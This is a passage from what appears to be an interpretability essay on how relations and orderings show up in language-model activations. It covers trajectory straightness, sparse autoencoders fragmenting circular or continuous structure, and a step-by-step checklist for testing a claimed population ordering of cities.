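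Hosseini and colleagues found that a straighter path through the activation vectors of successive tokens went with success in one kind of task but not in another. They measured how sharply the path bends by the average angle between one step and the next. In walks around a six-by-six grid, longer prompts made the path straighter in the middle layers and improved the model's ability to tell neighbours from other words. Straightness and this ability had a correlation of 0.87, but it was calculated from averages at only five prompt lengths, and almost any two quantities that grow with prompt length would be correlated.

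When the prompt instead gave examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals, the path became straighter over the repeated formatting between question and answer, but not progressively straighter over the answers, even when they were correct. In a set of riddles, the path over the answers became less straight as the prompt included more examples. A researcher who treated straight paths as the mark of successful learning would wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing from these examples.

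### When no structure appears

A network may be able to use a relation that its activations don't show. It may keep the relation in its weights, retrieve it from the prompt or work it out in writing.

A network that compares two numbers from 1 to 10 could have one group of ten units for the first number and another for the second. An output unit adds k when the k-th unit of the first group is on and subtracts k when the k-th unit of the second group is on, so 7 and 4 give 3. A positive output means that the first number is larger. The network correctly compares all 90 pairs of different numbers, although the vectors for the numbers are all equally far apart. The order is in the weights of the output unit. A researcher would also find it in the activations one step later, because the output is larger when the first number exceeds the second by more. But a network with a separate unit and a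 stored answer for each of the 90 pairs would not need to put the numbers in order at any stage.

Attention can supply a relation from the prompt, as the induction circuit does with neighbours on the grid. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test with artificial sequences, in which removing all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters remained slightly better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A relation can also appear only inside a head, as when heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku align the character count with the line width.

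Written reasoning can replace a stored order as well, as Russin and colleagues' double dissociation showed.

Researchers can miss structure that is present in a network if they look at the wrong components. Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. Given enough of the list, the model followed the scrambled order, but the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week. The new ring appeared only in the third and fourth components, so the usual two-dimensional plot would not have shown it.

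### How sparse autoencoders can hide an order

Sparse autoencoders, a popular method for examining activations, can break up an order that is present in them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Each feature has a strength of zero or more, and in one common version training penalises the total strength. Researchers then describe each feature by what makes it active, such as "French text".

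Suppose a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle of radius 1. An autoencoder could describe every month with four features, pointing right, up, left and down. A month at 30 degrees would need a strength of 0.87 on one feature and 0.5 on another, for a total of 1.37. A feature pointing directly at that month would need a strength of only 1. Training therefore favours a separate feature for each month, if the autoencoder has room for enough features.

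The resulting code has one unit per month. The feature strengths for any two months are 1.41 apart, so December is no closer to January than to June. The order is still present in the directions of the features, whose cosine similarity is 0.87 for neighbouring months, 0.5 for months two apart and −1 for opposite months. A researcher can rebuild the circle by comparing these directions, but would find twelve apparently unrelated month detectors by reading only the feature descriptions.

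Features also split a continuous quantity into ranges, and a longer list of features allows narrower ranges. Such splitting is less likely if the quantity lies on a straight line starting at zero, because one feature of varying strength can then represent all of it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, ten directions each respond to a different range of character counts. Gurnee and colleagues could recognise that the ten represent a single quantity because they also examined the curve on which the counts lie.

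An and colleagues also found features for ranges of coordinates. They report that different spatial tasks share only 12 to 18 per cent of their features, and take this as evidence that the model handles the tasks separately. They may be right, but two tasks could rely on the same curve and still share few features if the autoencoder divided the curve differently for each task.

### Checks, in order

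Suppose a researcher claims that a language model represents ten cities in order of population. The first checks below need only the model's activations, and the later ones test how the model uses them.

1. Name the relation and the reader. Here the relation is "has more people than", and the reader is whatever part of the model chooses between two cities. If the model has already settled on an answer by layer 15, a neat line of cities in layer 25 can't explain it.

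2. Hold out whole cities. The probe has to place a city that was absent from its training, so it must predict a number instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. Garg and Shani's probe chose from a fixed set, and they had to exclude 53 of 295 spatial test cases because the new relation never appeared in training. Their results can't show whether the relations have an order. If a linear probe fails here, it is worth trying a reader that can follow a curve.

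3. Compare the result with shuffled labels. The researcher reassigns the ten populations at random many times, repeats the whole procedure including the held-out cities, and checks how often a shuffled order does as well as the true one. Shuffling won't rule out a different quantity that rises with population, such as how often people write about a city. To separate the two, the researcher needs some large cities that people seldom mention and some small ones that they mention often.

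4. Intervene along the structure. If the model reads population from a line, moving the fifth-largest city past the fourth should reverse the answer for that pair and leave the other pairs alone. An equally large move in a random direction should do much less. Erasing the line altogether is a weaker test, since a model can lose accuracy for many reasons. In Russin and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B passed the erasure test but not the reversal test.

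5. Test a new task. A line that helps the model to compare two cities may be inert when it has to name a city whose population lies between two others. The researcher should also tell the model the populations and repeat the task, as Lepori and colleagues did with coordinates. If it still fails, the difficulty lies in the task and not in access to the order.

6. Look for another process that could do the work. The model might recall sentences that compare particular cities, or copy from a ranking in the prompt. The researcher can remove the heads that copy and, in a separate test, erase the line. If the answers survive without the line but fail without the heads, the line is probably a by-product.
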